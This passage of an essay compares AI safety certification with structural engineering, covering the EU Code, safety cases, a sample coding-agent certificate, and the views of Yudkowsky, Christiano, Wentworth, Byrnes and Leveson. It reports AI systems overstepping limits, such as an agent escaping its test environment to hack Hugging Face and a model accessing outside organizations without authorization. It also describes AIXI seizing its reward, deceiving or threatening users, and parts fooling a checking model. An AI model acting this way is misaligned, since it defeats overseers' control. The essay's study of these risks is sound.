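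| What the margin must allow for | Example in the Code | Nearest counterpart in steel design |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | The model becomes more capable after the assessment | Load factor, for loads larger than expected |
| Assessments | Tests fail to draw out everything the model can do | Allowance for errors in the analysis |
| Safety measures | Users get around them or switch them off | Resistance factor, for members weaker than calculated |

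Unlike structural standards, the Code does not specify how large the safety margin should be. A steel designer multiplies live load by 1.6 and yield strength by 0.90, while a developer who has signed the Code must choose a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". Even if the Code gave a numerical factor, developers could not always apply it, because Measure 3.4 allows them to estimate risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

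The Code also has no common table of loads. Two engineers separately designing the same office start from the same live load because both look it up in ASCE 7, but each AI developer defines its own tiers. Two companies with similar models could set different tiers and margins and both comply, and the regulator would struggle to tell which model was safer. Without a stock of trusted designs to calibrate against, the drafters could only have guessed at a numerical margin.

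The Code is stronger on the limits of an approval. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to explain in a report why the risks are acceptable, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Those conditions are similar to the weight limit on a bridge. Measure 7.6 lists reasons for revising the report, including a change in the model's capabilities, access to new tools, more computing power while it runs, a new use and a serious incident. In a building, a new use might be moving a library into an office. If the developer changes the model on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or one of two other exceptions applies.

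However, unlike a building's owner, who has to wait for a permit, the developer itself judges whether its model's risks are acceptable. It gives its report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, or in some cases up to 15 business days later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

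Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had accessed three outside organizations without authorization. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible,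 confirmed that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the companies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and they think the exemption includes testing. This would be a serious gap for a standard based on stated loads. Most of the deaths that Terwel and colleagues counted happened during construction or rebuilding. An AI system can also do harm before release, so a certificate that starts at release would miss part of the load.

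### Safety cases

Where no code supplies the loads and margins, engineers in some industries write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A designer who follows a code shows that the structure meets the numbers set by the code committee, while an engineer writing a safety case must also justify the numbers used. The justification that Measure 7.2 calls for is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one.

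Suppose a developer claims that a coding agent is acceptably safe for maintaining a company's billing software. The claim might rest on four others: the agent can reach only computers on a fixed list, the tests drew out its full abilities, a second AI model stops nearly all harmful commands, and the company will keep that second model running. The developer supports each of these with evidence, such as test results, network records or a contract. A critic can then attack one claim at a time instead of arguing whether the agent is safe in general.

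In the same structure, small doubts about each claim add up quickly. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the four claims and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If at most one claim can be false, the chance is 80%.

Doubt about the argument can also swamp the failure rate that the argument is meant to establish. Say that a safety case puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, and that a reviewer is 90% sure the reasoning is sound. If it is unsound, the reviewer thinks the chance could be 1 in 10. The overall chance is then

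0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

or about 1 in 92. If the developer improves its claim to 1 in a million, the overall chance falls only to about 1 in 100. If it leaves the claim alone and raises the reviewer's confidence to 99%, the chance falls to about 1 in 500. Gross errors limit the calculations for buildings in the same way.

The reviewer's 90% is also hard to justify. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) worked through a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, though trying to do so helped them improve the case. For now, a safety case is more useful for showing a regulator where an argument is weak than for proving that a failure rate is as low as one in a million.

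### A sample certificate

A certificate would put the conclusions of a safety case in a form that a buyer or an inspector could check. The one below is for an imaginary method that makes a coding agent follow its instructions. All the figures are invented.

| Item | What the certificate states |
|---|---|
| Method | Training on people's ratings, plus a second AI model that checks each command before it runs |
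| Use | Maintaining billing software on a fixed list of computers, including tests before release; no access to medical devices and no work on training other AI models |
| Serious failures | Leaking or destroying data, acting outside the listed computers, interfering with the second model |
| Capability range | Systems that complete, at least half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 16 hours, but no longer ones |
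| Number of actions | 10 million |
| Attackers assumed | Outsiders who can plant text in files and web pages that the agent reads; not employees, and not anyone able to retrain the model |
| Tolerated failure rate | A 1% chance of one or more serious failures over the life of the certificate |
| Margin | The method must also pass on systems that can handle 32-hour tasks, with a measured failure rate no more than a third of the tolerated one |
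| Expiry | After six months or 10 million actions, or on any change to the model, its tools or its use, whichever comes first |

The tolerated failure rate and the number of actions together determine how reliable each action must be. The formula is the same as for return periods, with actions in place of years. To keep the chance of at least one serious failure over 10 million actions at 1%, the chance per action must be no more than about 1 in a billion, or 1 in 3 billion with the margin. At 1 in a billion per action, the chance of at least one serious failure would rise to nearly 10% if the company ran the agent for 100 million actions, and to 63% for a billion. As with floods, the formula assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely.

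One in a billion is nine nines, and measuring such a rate is a separate problem. Reaching it would also be expensive. A commenter on Byrnes's post who worked for years on large cloud systems reports that after about three nines, each further nine requires far greater sacrifices of money, features and development speed. The certificate lets the developer narrow the agent's use instead, which is cheaper. If only 10,000 of the agent's actions could do serious damage, because the rest run on copies of the data that the company can restore, those actions would need a failure rate of 1 in a million instead of 1 in a billion. Engineers make the same choice when they post a lower weight limit on an old bridge instead of rebuilding it.

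A form like this also makes disagreements easier to settle. A critic who thinks employees are the most likely attackers can object to one line of the certificate, and the developer can either test against employees or tell buyers that it hasn't. Another developer could seek approval to use the same method for a pharmacy's software, with a lower tolerated rate, much as the same steel beam can go into a barn or a hospital.

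The capability range may be the hardest part of the certificate to enforce. A highway department can weigh a truck before it reaches the bridge, but an AI system may become more capable while the certificate is in force, because its owner gives it new tools or more computing power. Someone would have to keep measuring it. Once the system can handle tasks longer than 16 hours, the certificate no longer covers it, even if nothing has gone wrong.

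## The case for requiring safety at any level of capability

The sample certificate depends on an estimate of what the AI system can do. If the estimate is too low, nobody has shown that the system is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the safety of an advanced AI should not rest on such estimates.

### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. The AI passes if it would stay aligned, or at least fail safely. If it would do something catastrophic, Yudkowsky wants designers to treat that as a bug and fix it, even if they are sure the AI will never be that powerful.

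To pass the omnipotence test, an AI only has to notice that something strange has happened, save its state and stop. It doesn't have to make good use of unlimited power, and Yudkowsky accepts that there may be no safe way for it to use such power at all. This requirement resembles the limiter on many modern cranes, which stops the hoist when a load is too heavy for the boom's position. A bridge is a poorer comparison because it can't turn a truck away.

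Having programmers watch an AI for unexpected gains in power, ready to pause it, works only if the AI never gains power faster than a person can react. Yudkowsky would instead build the AI to detect its own new capabilities and wait for a programmer's approval before using them, so that nobody has to guess how fast the gains will come. Similarly, forbidding specific plans works only if programmers anticipate every harmful option the AI might discover. An AI restricted to a few approved kinds of plans will leave new options alone until someone approves them, even if it discovers thousands.

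In both cases the weaker design relies on a guess about what the AI can't do. Yudkowsky calls such guesses "load-bearing premises" and wants to keep them out of the main argument for safety, because people have no good way to establish a firm upper limit on what an advanced AI can do.

### Why a failure in an impossible case might matter

Yudkowsky also thinks that a failure in an extreme case usually exposes a more general flaw. Suppose NASA found that a rocket's software would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the software had a serious bug, since correct software wouldn't blow up the rocket no matter where the planets were.

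*AI safety mindset*, a companion piece, describes an AI design with a flaw of this kind. AIXI, an idealized AI defined mathematically by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, chooses whatever actions will bring it the most reward. Hutter imagined people training AIXI to do what they wanted by controlling its reward. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the reward signal itself. Its goal stays the same throughout, but it does as its trainers wish only until it is strong enough to push them aside.

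But not every failure in an extreme case exposes a mistake. A bridge that is strong enough for a 40-ton truck can collapse under an 80-ton one without any mistake in its design. In the NASA example, by contrast, the planets lining up triggers a mistake that was already in the software. AIXI resembles that software because its designers gave it the wrong goal from the start. An AI that learned from examples might be more like the bridge. It could have a good approximation of what people want that gets worse as its situation becomes less familiar, and failing with unlimited power would then show only that the approximation has limits.

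Yudkowsky would not find that reassuring. He contrasts bridge builders, who can presume that a competent design will probably stand, with computer security experts, who presume that a new scheme is broken.

The test is also hard to apply to present systems. Nobody can give an AI unlimited power and watch what happens, so designers have to work out the answer theoretically. They can do that for AIXI because Hutter specified exactly what it maximizes. Nobody can read a trained language model's goals from its billions of parameters, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether the model passed.

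The NASA standard is expensive too, and *AI safety mindset* limits it to work where failure would be catastrophic and has to be prevented the first time, such as building a space probe or writing software for a reactor's control rods. The maker of a word processor can reasonably wait until a customer complains to fix a problem. Even projects run to the NASA standard sometimes fail.

### Estimates as a second line of defense

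Yudkowsky still wants designers to estimate what an AI can do. *Niceness is the first line of defense* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes an AI that does not want to hurt anyone as the first defense, and measures such as cutting off its internet access as backstops. *Non-adversarial principle*, from Arbital, the wiki where Yudkowsky published much of this work, applies the same order to an off-switch. Designers should first try to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then think about how to guard it.

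The omnipotence test applies to the first defense. When planning the second defense, designers assume that the first has failed and ask what would stop an AI with realistic powers. Yudkowsky's example is an AI built not to seek unapproved contact with the outside world. Its designers might still put the hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and check for nearby cellphone towers. Those precautions depend on estimates of the AI's abilities, which Yudkowsky accepts because they are not the main reason to believe the AI is safe.

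The certificate for the coding agent reverses this order. It relies mainly on a measured capability range, a fixed list of computers and a second model that checks commands, and it does not require evidence that the agent would behave well without them. Yudkowsky would probably accept all three as extra precautions but reject the certificate.

### Scalable methods

Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, asks for less. In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, he calls a method scalable if it will keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. He does not want to settle for methods that will eventually break down or that need constant new ideas to keep up.

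His example of a method that fails this requirement uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The user gives the system tasks and presses a button to reward it when it succeeds. This works well with a weak system. But if the system becomes a world-class party planner, the user can no longer tell a good plan from one that merely looks good, and so rewards plans that merely look good. The system also pursues only the reward, so as it becomes more capable, it may find that deceiving or threatening the user works better than planning parties.

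Christiano's other example is a car that learns to drive by copying a human expert. A person takes a few tenths of a second to react to brake lights, so the car copies that unnecessary delay. At 60 miles an hour, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds about 26 feet of travel. However good the learning system becomes, the car will not drive much better than a person. Christiano counts this as a failure to scale because cars that pursue a stated goal, such as a smooth ride without crashes, would outperform it. Developers may abandon a safe method that holds their systems back, whereas a structural engineer would have no reason to reject a sound beam because a competitor's was stronger.

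Christiano limits the requirement in two ways that make it more practical than the omnipotence test. First, he argues that AI does not advance along a single scale of capability, so a method can only be called scalable with respect to a particular kind of progress. He would start with simple, foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers and better training procedures, and consider stranger ones later. Second, he limits how much further work a method may need. He would accept a method that made each future system 1% harder to deploy, or one that needed a fixed amount of work for every new use. He worries about methods that depend on insights nobody has had yet, or on an amount of work that is large compared with all of AI research.

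With those limits, scalability begins to resemble something that could be certified. A developer could state that a method should keep working after a hundredfold increase in computing power, but not after a switch to a new way of training. Building codes similarly treat wind and snow as separate loads, and a roof that passes for one may fail for the other. Building codes have no equivalent of the allowance for further work, because an engineer cannot certify a beam assuming that someone will strengthen it later.

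Christiano deliberately tests methods against worse conditions than he expects, in order to find problems to work on. To see whether a method scales, he imagines a system that always finds the output with the highest possible reward, while people get no better at designing rewards. He thinks a total lack of progress is implausible, and he guesses that AI would turn out well even without special work on controlling it. Similarly, an engineer who designs an office for a 700-year wind doesn't expect that wind. But the engineer can tell from wind records how rare it is, while Christiano has only his judgment about which kinds of progress are worth considering.

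That judgment could be badly wrong. In Arbital's *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano considers the objection that someone who followed this advice decades ago would have studied how to control expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and that the work would be of little use today. He replies that it would still have compared well with a head start on abstract theory, because the theory is easy to catch up on and expert systems had perhaps a 10% chance of going far beyond human ability. This is a reasonable defense of a research plan, but it would not satisfy someone relying on a certificate, who needs the method to work on the AI that developers actually build.

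### Wentworth's wooden truss

In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote a post about GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, and argued at length with John Maxwell in the comments. Maxwell expected a later model of the same type to understand human values well, and thought there were already some straightforward ways one might build a safe and helpful AI. He complained that people who worried about AI kept changing their argument. By his account, they first said that a safe AI was very hard to build, and when someone suggested how to build one, they said that the stakes were too high for anything short of perfection.

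Wentworth compared Maxwell's suggestions to answering "it's very hard to design a long bridge" with a picture of a wooden truss. The truss might well stand, but the same design is certain to fail at a large enough size, and nobody knows the corresponding limit for alignment methods.

Wentworth is right about trusses. Doubling every dimension of a truss multiplies its weight by eight but the cross-sectional area of each member by only four, so the stress from its own weight doubles. An engineer can calculate in advance the length at which a truss can hold up only itself. If a 50-foot truss uses 5% of its strength to support its own weight, the same design scaled up to 1,000 feet would use all of it, leaving none for traffic.

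Maxwell replied that Wentworth had changed the subject from whether the bridge design could be extended to the very heavy trucks the bridge would have to carry. Wentworth answered that he had been discussing the extension all along. The first step in extending a bridge design, he wrote, is to find "which piece fails under load if we just elongate everything." For an alignment method, that means finding exactly how it fails as the AI becomes more capable.

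Wentworth's example is a network trained on photographs that people have labeled as showing a koala or not. With limited computing power, the network may do best by learning what koalas look like, but with enough it can do better by modeling whatever produced the labels, including the labelers and their mistakes. If people instead label which outcomes they value, the network learns what makes them approve of an outcome, which is not always what is good for them. Christiano's party planner goes wrong in the same way.

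Maxwell proposed training several models that all fit the labels, then asking people about the cases where the models disagree, or acting only where they all agree. Wentworth argued that this missed the problem, which is that the labels precisely specify the wrong thing, not that they are ambiguous. If all the labelers make the same mistake, every model that fits the labels well will repeat it, and there will be no disagreement to reveal it.

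Maxwell also objected that nobody had properly defended the claim that every simple method breaks at some scale. Wentworth said the argument could be made in one sentence, by asking what a system with enough computing power to predict the labels perfectly would do. That is a good argument that methods of this kind have a limit, but it doesn't show where that limit is, and Wentworth said nobody had more than an extreme upper bound for it. He also conceded that he had not clearly separated the question of whether a method would produce an aligned AI from whether it would keep doing so as systems grew. He wrote that Maxwell's methods might work in the short term on weak systems but would not work on the powerful ones he cared about.

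A supporter of certification could accept nearly all of this, since engineers also rely on designs with limits once they know roughly where those limits are. Wentworth's argument is most damaging to a certificate when the developer has tested a method at one size and assumed it will work at the next.

### Differences in power between parts

Many proposed safety methods use one AI system to check another, like the second model in the sample certificate. Their safety depends on the relative capability of the two systems as well as on how capable each one is. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of an AI in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the first part becomes much more capable than the second, it may produce plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. MIRI describes a similar failure in an agent with one part that forms beliefs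 and another that uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes too capable, it may try to fool the first.

In the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a system to stay safe even if one of its parts became all-knowing and the others did not. He thought this would be nice but very ambitious, and he did not expect large differences in power between parts to develop without anyone noticing. He also anticipated the reply that if a big enough difference would cause a failure, nobody should trust that the actual difference is small enough. He did not find this persuasive when people can say "relatively precisely" how small a difference is safe.

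Yudkowsky answered that he did want safety in that case, and that the designers should have built the AI to detect when one part gets too far ahead of another and then limit that part or shut down. He asked Christiano what mechanism would keep the system safe otherwise. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had called the situation unlikely, not safe.

In structural terms, Christiano was talking about the load and Yudkowsky about the resistance, but their proposals are closer than they appear in the exchange. To build a system that shuts down when one part gets "too far" ahead, a designer has to set a limit, and Christiano thought people could supply that number. Yudkowsky's version adds an automatic cutoff, so the system would still be safe if it reached the limit more often than Christiano expected.

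It is less clear how often people can supply that number. One commenter on *Robustness to scale* wrote that there is often strong evidence about relative capabilities. For example, if an AI checks the next version of itself, people may need to assume only that one more small step of training doesn't make it much better. Another replied that training can improve one side of an uneven contest faster than the other, so the ability to suggest plans might improve much faster than the ability to check them. A third, drawing on the study of complex systems, warned that properties that seem to hold at every scale usually hold over only some orders of magnitude.

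Garrabrant worries about any alignment proposal that isn't robust to changes in capability, because he thinks AI is still near the bottom of an S-shaped curve and large differences could appear quickly. He concedes that people may have to depend on less robust systems and be careful not to push them too far, but writes that they should at least realize they are doing so.

### How much failure Yudkowsky would accept

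In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He began by saying that he was not asking for proof, perfect agreement with human values or absolute certainty of survival. He would accept an AGI that could carry out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that nearly all the difficulty lay in making it less than nearly certain that the AGI would kill everyone, and that reducing the chance to under 5% would then take only slightly more effort.

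No building code tolerates a risk anywhere near 50%. For an ordinary office, the American target for the chance of a sudden failure that spreads widely is about 1 in 32,000 over 50 years. Yudkowsky thought that existing techniques would not achieve even a 50% risk, and he was not recommending that figure as a good standard.

Yudkowsky's tolerance for risk is compatible with the omnipotence test because the two apply to different things. An engineer accepts a small chance that a finished building will fall, but would never leave a known error in the drawings in the hope that the safety factor will cover it. Yudkowsky treats an AI that would do harm if it could as a known error, however unlikely it is to get the opportunity. Joe Carlsmith, who thinks unlimited power is the wrong standard to focus on, would say that an AI has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters.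 The two could agree on a tolerated chance of disaster and still disagree about whether a particular AI should pass, because only Carlsmith would need to know what situations it will meet.

In the same list, Yudkowsky separately objects to certifying weak systems. He says that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. He thinks an alignment method has to work on a system powerful enough to prevent that, and on the first attempt, because a failure at that level would leave nobody alive to try again.

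## The case for copying engineering's understanding before its margins

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a February 2026 post, Steven Byrnes argues that Achiam is wrong to want hundreds of pages of specification, but that AGI will need nearly everything else that careful engineers do. From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and spacecraft instruments. He worked on early designs himself, and does not call himself an expert. He says margins come late, because engineers derive them from a detailed model of how a device works and how it can fail.

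### What high-reliability engineers do

Engineers on such projects know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about. A bridge should not fall, and should not sway more than a set amount under a stated traffic load and wind. They also know the environment it must work in, including temperatures, vibrations, loads and anyone who might try to break it. They model the performance of the whole device, starting from the tolerances of single components, and the model has to predict firmly that the device will work. It includes the chance and consequences of each component failing, which engineers use to decide what margins, backups and inspections the device needs.

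They then use tests to check the model as well as the device. Suppose a sensor's random error must have a standard deviation of no more than 10 units, and the team expects 6 from the detector, 3 from the amplifier and 2 from the converter. If the three are independent, the total should be √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7. The team measures 9.5. The sensor passes, but an unlisted source is adding about 6.4, more than any of the listed ones, and nobody can say whether it will grow in the cold or after a year in use. Byrnes wants tests that produce enough measurements to expose gaps like this one. Even then, he writes, nobody really counts on the device until realistic full-scale tests have also matched the predictions.

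The last practice is organizational. Staff inspect the components, the assemblies and the finished product, often with tedious checklists. They analyze faults and near misses, and they care about getting the work right even when nobody is watching. Their suppliers have to do the same. The owner of the Boston molasses tank did almost none of this.

The sample certificate for a coding agent has a stated use and environment and a required test. It has no model that predicts how often the agent will fail, so nobody could derive its figure of 1 in a billion from how the agent works.

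### An AI that founds and runs a company

Byrnes asks how these practices would apply to an AGI whose owner wants it to make $250 billion the way Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running a company. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written down what he should do. For example, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented it. An AGI in his place would work on tasks that people cannot now imagine, judge its success by standards learned from long experience, and make decisions too fast for people to check. Byrnes thinks this is why such an AI would be so valuable.

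One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do, perhaps starting with the law. Byrnes replies that an AI that obeys the letter of the list will find loopholes however long the list is, while for an AI that obeys its spirit, the single line "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey either the letter or the spirit.

Byrnes is too quick to dismiss long lists. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the long document that the company uses to train and evaluate its models, and explains why "be helpful and safe" is not enough. People disagree about what is helpful and safe, and making a model more intelligent does not settle which tradeoffs it should make. A one-line rule would leave those decisions to the model and give people nothing specific to debate. With a detailed specification, an outsider can tell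 whether a model's odd behavior is intended.

This is a good reason to write down what a model should do, but Byrnes also doubts that the model will do it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully follow the specification. Training sometimes lags behind the document or accidentally teaches the opposite, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI tests for compliance with a few representative examples of each rule and reports broad improvement over time. It calls the specification "an interface, not an implementation." A bridge designer's calculations, by contrast, are mostly about implementation, and they let the designer predict how the bridge will behave under an untried load.

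The commenter who described the continuing growth of developers' specifications broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI, but added that many people trust that trend more than an abstract argument that AGI will be different.

### Getting it right the first time

Byrnes argues first that engineers' practices don't fit AGI, and then that AGI can't be made safe without them. His example is NASA's Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the corona, the sun's outer atmosphere. His former coworkers built a package of sensors and electronics for it. They could test the package against heat and radiation on the ground but not in the corona, where it had to work the first time, and did. They had understood the device well enough to know what their tests implied about conditions they could not reproduce.

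AGI developers will also be able to run some tests safely. But the first time AGIs spread around the world, invent new technologies and have a chance to make their power permanent, they will have to make decisions that people are happy with. Byrnes thinks achieving this will require at least the engineers' practices, which would make it "very difficult" rather than "hopeless". He guesses that a workable specification would describe an AGI's motivation or disposition instead of its actions, but says he doesn't know what that would look like. He also thinks AI companies lack the ability, culture, time and usually even the desire to work this way.

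The probe's builders had one advantage in knowing roughly how much heat and radiation it would meet, much as a designer looks up a wind speed. But Byrnes expects AGIs to work in a world that millions of other AGIs are changing, while all of them keep learning.

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by improving AI gradually and fixing faults as they appear. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a nuclear weapon of a certain size will ignite the atmosphere by testing one a tenth as powerful, then two-tenths, and so on, until the test that finds the limit causes the disaster. The comparison assumes that nothing goes visibly wrong before then, but buildings often crack or sag before they fall. AI developers have had warnings too, such as the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face. Gradual testing helps if serious failures resemble the earlier, smaller ones, and Byrnes gives only general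 reasons to think they won't.

### Reliability and robustness

A commenter proposed starting with narrow targets, and Byrnes agreed that these were better than nothing. But he compared them to a plan for safe cars that works as long as the cars stay on a warm, dry indoor track and go no faster than 10 kilometers per hour, while a single car driven fast in cold rain would still crash.

The rain is an example of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. Byrnes calls a system reliable if it consistently does a specific thing in a specific situation, and robust if it also holds up under distribution shift. (Structural engineers use "robustness" to mean a structure's ability to suffer local damage without disproportionate collapse.) He is willing to believe developers can make language models 99.99% reliable.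 He doubts their robustness because, after years of work, nobody has built one that users can't jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules).

Suppose a car completes 99.99% of its trips on dry days but only 10% in the rain, and that 1% of trips are in the rain. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0091,

or about 1 in 110. If its makers raise the dry figure to 99.999%, a tenfold improvement, the overall rate is still about 1 in 111. Almost all the failures happen in the rain, so further work on the track is nearly wasted.

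A certificate could restrict how an AI is used, just as a car's certificate could forbid driving in the rain. Another commenter gave examples of AI that would be very useful within tight limits, such as a system that proves theorems people can verify, or one that writes software in a sealed environment. Byrnes replies that an AI that could run companies by itself for years would be worth so much that someone will try to build it, and certifying other AI for narrow uses does nothing to prevent that.

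### Specifying unsafe states

Nancy Leveson's method, which one commenter recommended to Byrnes, does not require a list of everything a system should do. Achiam had earlier recommended Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* to the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who summarized it in the Alignment Newsletter. The book's main thesis is that other fields' safety practices are no longer good enough, which makes it a surprising choice for Achiam, who wants AI developers to adopt them.

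Leveson (2026) explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that engineers use safety margins and redundancy mainly to protect against parts that break. Software doesn't wear out, and it usually contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Designers identify hazardous states, which could lead to a loss, and design controls that keep the system out of them.

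Her technique for this, STPA, has four steps that could be applied to the coding agent. The company first names a loss, such as destroyed billing records, and a hazardous state that could lead to it, such as the agent having permission to change the only copy of the records while it acts on text from an outsider. It then maps who controls what and what information each controller receives. Next it looks for unsafe control actions, such as the second AI model approving a command to delete the records. Finally it works out how such an action could occur. For example, the second model might receive the command but not where it will run, and treat the records as a backup, even though both models are working as designed. The company could show the second model where each command will run, or take away the agent's permission to change the only copy.

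Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with ethylbenzene. Everyone believed ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst inside. Scientists had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, and the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it.

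MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) describes reliability engineering as managing the long-term risk of equipment failure. The explosion at Moerdijk happened even though the safety equipment worked. A control that stopped the heating when pressure or temperature rose too high might have prevented it, even if nobody suspected the catalyst, but the plant's control system had no such stop. Specifying states is attractive because one limit on pressure covers many causes of excess pressure, including some that nobody has thought of.

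The designers still have to think of the right state. Leveson also describes a fertilizer plant where an experienced team, using an older method, recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for shutting off a gas supply valve, which contributed to a hydrogen fire. For an AI with very broad abilities, the list of unsafe states could be as hard to complete as Achiam's specification. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) nonetheless applies Leveson's method to AI, to help safety staff trace how people could lose control of the systems they are responsible for. However, an earlier post, *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*, suggested that engineers' safety tools, which suit concrete and bounded problems, might help only with fairly predictable AI.

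Anton Troynikov suggested in reply to Byrnes that engineers work with what they can know about an AGI, such as how much computing power and electricity it needs. They could build a switch that cuts the power to its datacenter, and a switch is simple enough to make highly reliable. But the switch would protect people only while the AGI ran in that datacenter and someone was willing to cut the power, and Byrnes worries about AGIs that have already spread.

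### A bridge that resonates

Shah and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, disagreed in an online discussion about whether mathematical guarantees can cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Shah imagined a bridge designer who assumes that no force on the bridge will exceed some value K and proves that the bridge will then stand, but it falls anyway because of resonance.

Resonance is what lets a child go high on a swing with small pushes. Every structure has natural frequencies at which it tends to vibrate, and pushes at one of those rhythms add to the movement each time. The movement grows until damping, the friction and other effects that drain its energy, removes as much energy per cycle as the pushes supply. For a simple structure with one natural frequency, the deflection, divided by the deflection that the same force would cause if it were steady, is eventually

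1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²).

Here r is the frequency of the force divided by the natural frequency, and ζ is the damping as a fraction of the smallest amount that would prevent swinging. At r = 1 the first term is zero and the ratio is 1/(2ζ), which is 50 with 1% damping.

| Frequency of the force, relative to the natural frequency | Deflection, relative to a steady force of the same size |
|---|---|
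| 0 (steady) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 1.0 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 |

Suppose the bridge behaves this way, has a design load of 100 tons and a factor of safety of 2, and so can hold a steady 200 tons. A force that swings between 4 tons down and 4 tons up at the natural frequency would eventually bend it as far as 200 tons would. After ten cycles the deflection would already be about 23 times the steady one. (The Tacoma Narrows bridge, which many textbooks give as an example of resonance, fell for a more complicated reason.)

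Kosoy replied that a proof covering every force up to K would cover rhythmic forces too, so Shah's designer must have assumed that the forces were steady. This is correct, but such a proof would require a very strong bridge. The worst force of size K reverses at full strength every half cycle and deflects the bridge about 64 times as far as a steady force of that size. Nobody would pay for a bridge that could hold 64 times its expected load, so the design also needs an assumption about frequency, for example that no rhythmic force comes within 10% of the natural frequency. A smooth rhythmic force then deflects the bridge at most 5.2 times as far as a steady force of the same size. Kosoy argued that a proof with realistic limits on both size and frequency protects a bridge from resonance even if its designer has never heard of it, because resonance follows from the equations of motion.

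Shah agreed that a designer doesn't need to know every way a bridge can fail, but he worried about where the assumptions come from. Designers who had never seen a bridge fall from resonance might choose a model that left out the rhythm of the wind, because they would have no reason to check it. He thought that in a complicated environment, people usually prove either nothing or something that rests on false assumptions. He thought confidence in safety often comes from tests, while Kosoy thought it comes from tests and theory together, and that people need more theory when the stakes are higher and the task is less familiar. A crew bound for Mars cannot rely on trial and error, and without theory its engineers would not know what their tests on Earth implied. Shah answered that people extrapolate without theorems all the time, as when they write new code or make a sandwich.

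Shah also thought that a complete theory might come too late. In his example, someone has to say whether 21 coin flips produced more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but misreads each flip 1% of the time. The other is perfect, but there is only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The first gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Relying on the second, and guessing if it isn't ready, gives the right answer 75% of the time. The imperfect machine does better partly because its errors are independent and small. An omission like the missing frequency could spoil all 21 readings at once.

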